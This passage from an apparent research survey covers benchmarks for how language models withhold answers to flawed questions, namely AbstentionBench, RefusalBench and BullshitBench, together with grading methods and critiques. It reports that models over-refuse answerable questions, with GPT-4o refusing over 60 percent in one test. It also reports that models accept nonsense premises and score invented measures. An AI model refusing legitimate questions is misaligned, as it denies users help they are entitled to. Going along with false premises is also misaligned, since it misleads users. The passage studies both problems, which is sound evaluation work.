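This design makes refusal rates easy to interpret. If a model declines 60 percent of the false-premise questions from a template and 55 percent of the sound ones, it is mostly reacting to the template. If it instead declines only 5 percent of the sound ones, it is detecting the false premises.

Böckling and colleagues accept either a refusal or an empty result on a false-premise question. But if a district has no cafes, "Which cafes are in this district?" still has a true answer, "none", while "How far is the district's cafe from the station?" has no true answer. A test of withholding should count these two kinds of question separately.

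The labels also depend on how complete the maps are. Böckling and colleagues point out that OpenStreetMap, which supplies much of the data, covers high-income and urban areas better than others. In a poorly mapped region, a pharmacy labeled as missing may exist but be unmapped, and a model that includes it would lose credit for a correct answer.

A system can also be right to refuse a sound question. Even with the relevant facts and tools for computation, the best of the nine models in the study got only 65.3 percent of answers right. It is better for a model to withhold a distance that it would get wrong. *Beyond "I Don't Know"* (2026) therefore separates uncertainty in the data from uncertainty in the model. An evaluator can separate the two by running each sound question a second time and requiring an answer. Withholding the first time was good judgment if the forced answer is wrong, and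 too cautious if it is right.

### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning

AbstentionBench, the test by Kirichenko and colleagues, covers its six scenarios with more than 35,000 questions from 20 datasets. They ran 20 models on it in 2025, and the best, Qwen 2.5 32B, abstained on 71 percent of the questions that called for it. Model size made little difference. Llama 3.1 scored 66 percent with 8 billion parameters and 68 percent with 405 billion.

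The best-known finding is that training models to reason made them worse at abstaining. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the ordinary models each was built from.

| Ordinary model | Abstained when it should | Reasoning version | Abstained when it should |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66% | DeepSeek R1 Distill | 46% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 71% | s1.1 | 43% |

The drops of 20 and 28 percentage points average 24, the figure other papers usually quote. *The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) notes that this average rests on just these two pairs. The setup may also have exaggerated the effect, because Kirichenko and colleagues ended s1.1's reasoning by inserting the words "Final Answer", which could have prompted an answer. Kirichenko and colleagues also found much smaller effects in other models. The last stage of training for two Tülu models, which rewarded checkable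 correct answers, lowered abstention by only 1 or 2 points. OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 66 percent, close to GPT-4o's 69.

Later work supports the direction of the finding more than its size. In September 2026 Tsvilodub and colleagues compared reasoning and ordinary versions of models from six families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The ordinary versions were on average better at abstaining than at answering, and the reverse was true of the reasoning versions. Part of that contrast could come from reasoning models answering better. Arena found that more reasoning didn't reliably help models spot nonsense and sometimes made them worse at it.

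Tsvilodub and colleagues also tested people, and all the reasoning models abstained less accurately than the 83 participants in the final analysis. The comparison somewhat favours the people, who had seen examples of both kinds of question and only had to click "Answerable" or "Not definitively answerable". The models had to point out the problem in their own replies, although their prompt included a warning that information might be missing.

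Access to search can also reduce abstention. In the study by Xie and colleagues, search raised nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions from 56 to 69 percent. Their average abstention rate on unanswerable questions fell from about 54 to 48 percent, but most of that fall came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which dropped from 61 to 28 percent. The other eight models' rates fell by an average of 2.5 points, so these results don't show that search makes a capable model much less likely to abstain. An evaluator should still test a system with the search tools its users will have.

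Kirichenko and colleagues focused on how many unanswerable questions the models abstained on, because they found that models rarely abstained without cause. The Inspect Evals rerun casts some doubt on that finding. Llama 3.1 8B again abstained on 66 percent of the unanswerable questions, but only 54 percent of its abstentions were on such questions (its precision). Averaging across datasets may explain part of the disagreement. Any model has high precision on a dataset of mostly unanswerable questions, so a model can have high precision on most datasets and still make many needless abstentions overall.

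### RefusalBench's graded changes

A pair of questions shows whether a system detects a flaw, but not how serious the flaw has to be before the system withholds an answer. Muhamed and colleagues built RefusalBench to measure this. They took questions that leading models answered correctly and used language models to alter the question or its source text, with 176 kinds of change. The test covers six categories of flaw, each with three levels of severity. The system should still answer at the low level and withhold at the medium and high levels.

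An evaluator could apply the same idea to a company's revenue. At the low level, the source gives $10 million and mentions an earlier forecast of $12 million, so the answer is still $10 million. At the medium level, two equally good reports give $10 million and $12 million. At the high level, one audited statement gives both figures for the same year. A system that withholds at every level is reacting to the second number without judging whether it matters.

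On RefusalBench questions with a single source document, GPT-4o failed to withhold in only 4.3 percent of the cases where it should have, but it also refused more than 60 percent of the questions it should have answered. At those rates, given 1,000 questions, including 100 that it should refuse, it would correctly refuse about 96 and wrongly refuse more than 540. In practice, there would probably be fewer wrong refusals, because the answerable questions in RefusalBench contain distractions that most users' questions don't.

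RefusalBench also requires the system to choose the right reason for withholding. GPT-4o did so in 54 percent of cases. Claude 4 Sonnet did best on single documents, with 73 percent of refusals correct, but fell to 36 percent with several documents. DeepSeek-R1 did best on that harder version, with 47 percent. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so the scores are more useful for showing how much a test's difficulty matters than for judging current systems.

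Some test items are faulty. Muhamed and colleagues kept a change only if every model on a panel approved it. A human expert then checked a sample from each test and passed 93 percent of the items from the single-document test and 88 percent from the other, harder test. Because roughly one item in eight on the harder test is faulty, even an excellent system might score well below 100 percent. An evaluator who uses a model to write questions should have a person check them, particularly the low-level changes, where one careless word can make a question unanswerable.

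### BullshitBench and its critics

BullshitBench, created by Peter Gostev, has 100 nonsense questions, 40 about software and 15 each about finance, law, medicine and physics. Many ask for measures that don't exist, such as fiduciary intensity. Three AI judges grade each reply as *clear pushback* if it rejects the premise, *partial challenge* if it raises a problem but still goes along with the premise, and *accepted nonsense* if it treats the question as valid.

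Gostev's project page listed 156 combinations of model and reasoning setting in May 2026. The newest entry, the chat version of GPT-5.5, clearly pushed back in 34 replies, partially challenged the nonsense in 39 and accepted it in 27. In Arena's slightly earlier results, Claude Sonnet 4.6 came first with 91 percent clear pushback. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 had 78 percent, the best result from a company other than Anthropic, and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro each had 48 percent.

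Ashita Orbis raises the main objection, arguing that the test penalises models that notice the nonsense but help anyway. For instance, all three judges gave zero to Gemini 2.0 Flash's scoring framework for fiduciary intensity, even though it opened with a caveat. Orbis searched 3,242 failed replies for explicit wording such as "not a real concept" and found it in 194, or 6 percent.

Orbis is right that "Detection Rate", the title on some of the project's charts, is misleading, because the test measures what a reply tells the user, not what the model noticed. But the zero for Gemini seems fair. Someone who asked for a score would get a method for calculating one, and a passing remark that the term isn't standard would not stop them from using it. Orbis acknowledges that scoring what the user sees is defensible for safety.

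The objection makes little difference to the ranking. When Orbis regraded the 194 replies as partial challenges, Anthropic's average rose from 1.352 to 1.364 on a scale from 0 to 2, OpenAI's from 0.769 to 0.782, and DeepSeek's from 0.428 to 0.483. A wider search that included words like "metaphor" matched about 25 percent of the failed replies, but those words are poor evidence of detection because they were more common in failed replies than in successful ones.

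Orbis also claims that reasoning can improve detection while lowering the score. Its example is Gemini 3 Pro, which told a user that there was "zero attributable elasticity" when it answered without reasoning. With reasoning, it called the same question "magnificent" and began to answer it. The second reply deserves its lower grade because the model accepted the premise, which is not better detection.

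A better criticism is that the grading may penalise useful help. The judges consider whether the answer outweighs the objection, so a long reply that corrects the premise and then scores the paragraph's clarity could lose marks for its length. This may have favoured Claude models, whose replies averaged about 1,500 characters, compared with about 3,900 for unrelated models. The Claude judge scored Anthropic's models slightly lower than the other two judges did, so favouritism by that judge doesn't explain their lead.

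BullshitBench's most serious weakness is that all 100 of its questions are nonsense. A program that replied "That question makes no sense" every time would get a perfect score. A model given a prompt like Wagner's, which made models dispute true and false premises alike, might too. High scores are therefore good evidence that a model can reject a premise, but no evidence that it does so only when it should. Adding 100 sound questions in the same professional vocabulary, such as "How many paragraphs of this resolution mention the duty of loyalty?", would largely fix this.

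### Grading hedged answers

A grader has to decide what counts as withholding. Searching for phrases like "I can't answer" misses most cases. Du and Hu found essentially no replies to impossible maths or code questions that consisted only of a refusal, even though models sometimes pointed out the problem in other words.

AI judges tend to make the opposite mistake with hedges, counting a hedged answer as an abstention. AbstentionBench's instructions let its judge count an approximate answer with a disclaimer as an abstention when the answer may be out of date. A judge applying that standard to the dog owner's question might count "about 100 milligrams, but please check with your vet" as an abstention, even though the owner now has a dose. Lim and colleagues' steered model, which often "abstained" and answered in the same reply, benefited from this kind of grading.

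Judges also miss real abstentions. On replies that people had labelled, the AbstentionBench judge, Llama 3.1 8B, recognised 83 percent of the abstentions. Its other published scores imply that it wrongly counted about 9 percent of the remaining replies as abstentions. If one system abstains on 70 of 100 void questions and another on 20, this judge would count about 61 and 24 abstentions, reducing the gap from 50 points to 37. The judge's prompt also included the label for whether the question called for abstention, which could bias its rating of a vague reply.

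Agreement between judges doesn't rule out such errors. The three judges in Xie and colleagues' study agreed with each other on 92 percent of abstention decisions, but their decisions matched human ones only 84 percent of the time.

It is safer to ask the grader narrower questions. For a request to score fiduciary intensity, two are enough to separate the main cases:

| Reply | Does it give a score for fiduciary intensity? | Does it explain that the measure doesn't exist? |
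|---|---|---|
| "7 out of 10." | Yes | No |
| "That isn't a real measure, but I'd say 7." | Yes | Yes |
| "I can't help with that." | No | No |
| "That isn't a real measure. For clarity, I'd give it 6." | No | Yes |

Only the reply that offers a clarity score should pass. *Soohak* applies a similar standard, marking a refusal as wrong if it doesn't address the mathematical flaw in the problem. Policy refusals need a separate test, as *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) recommends, because a safety filter blocks a void question without detecting that it is void.

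The evaluator should hide the expected answer from the grader and check the grader against a few hundred human-labeled replies, including many hedged ones. Repeating the test at several stated thresholds is also worthwhile, since changing the threshold hardly affected Moon's models.
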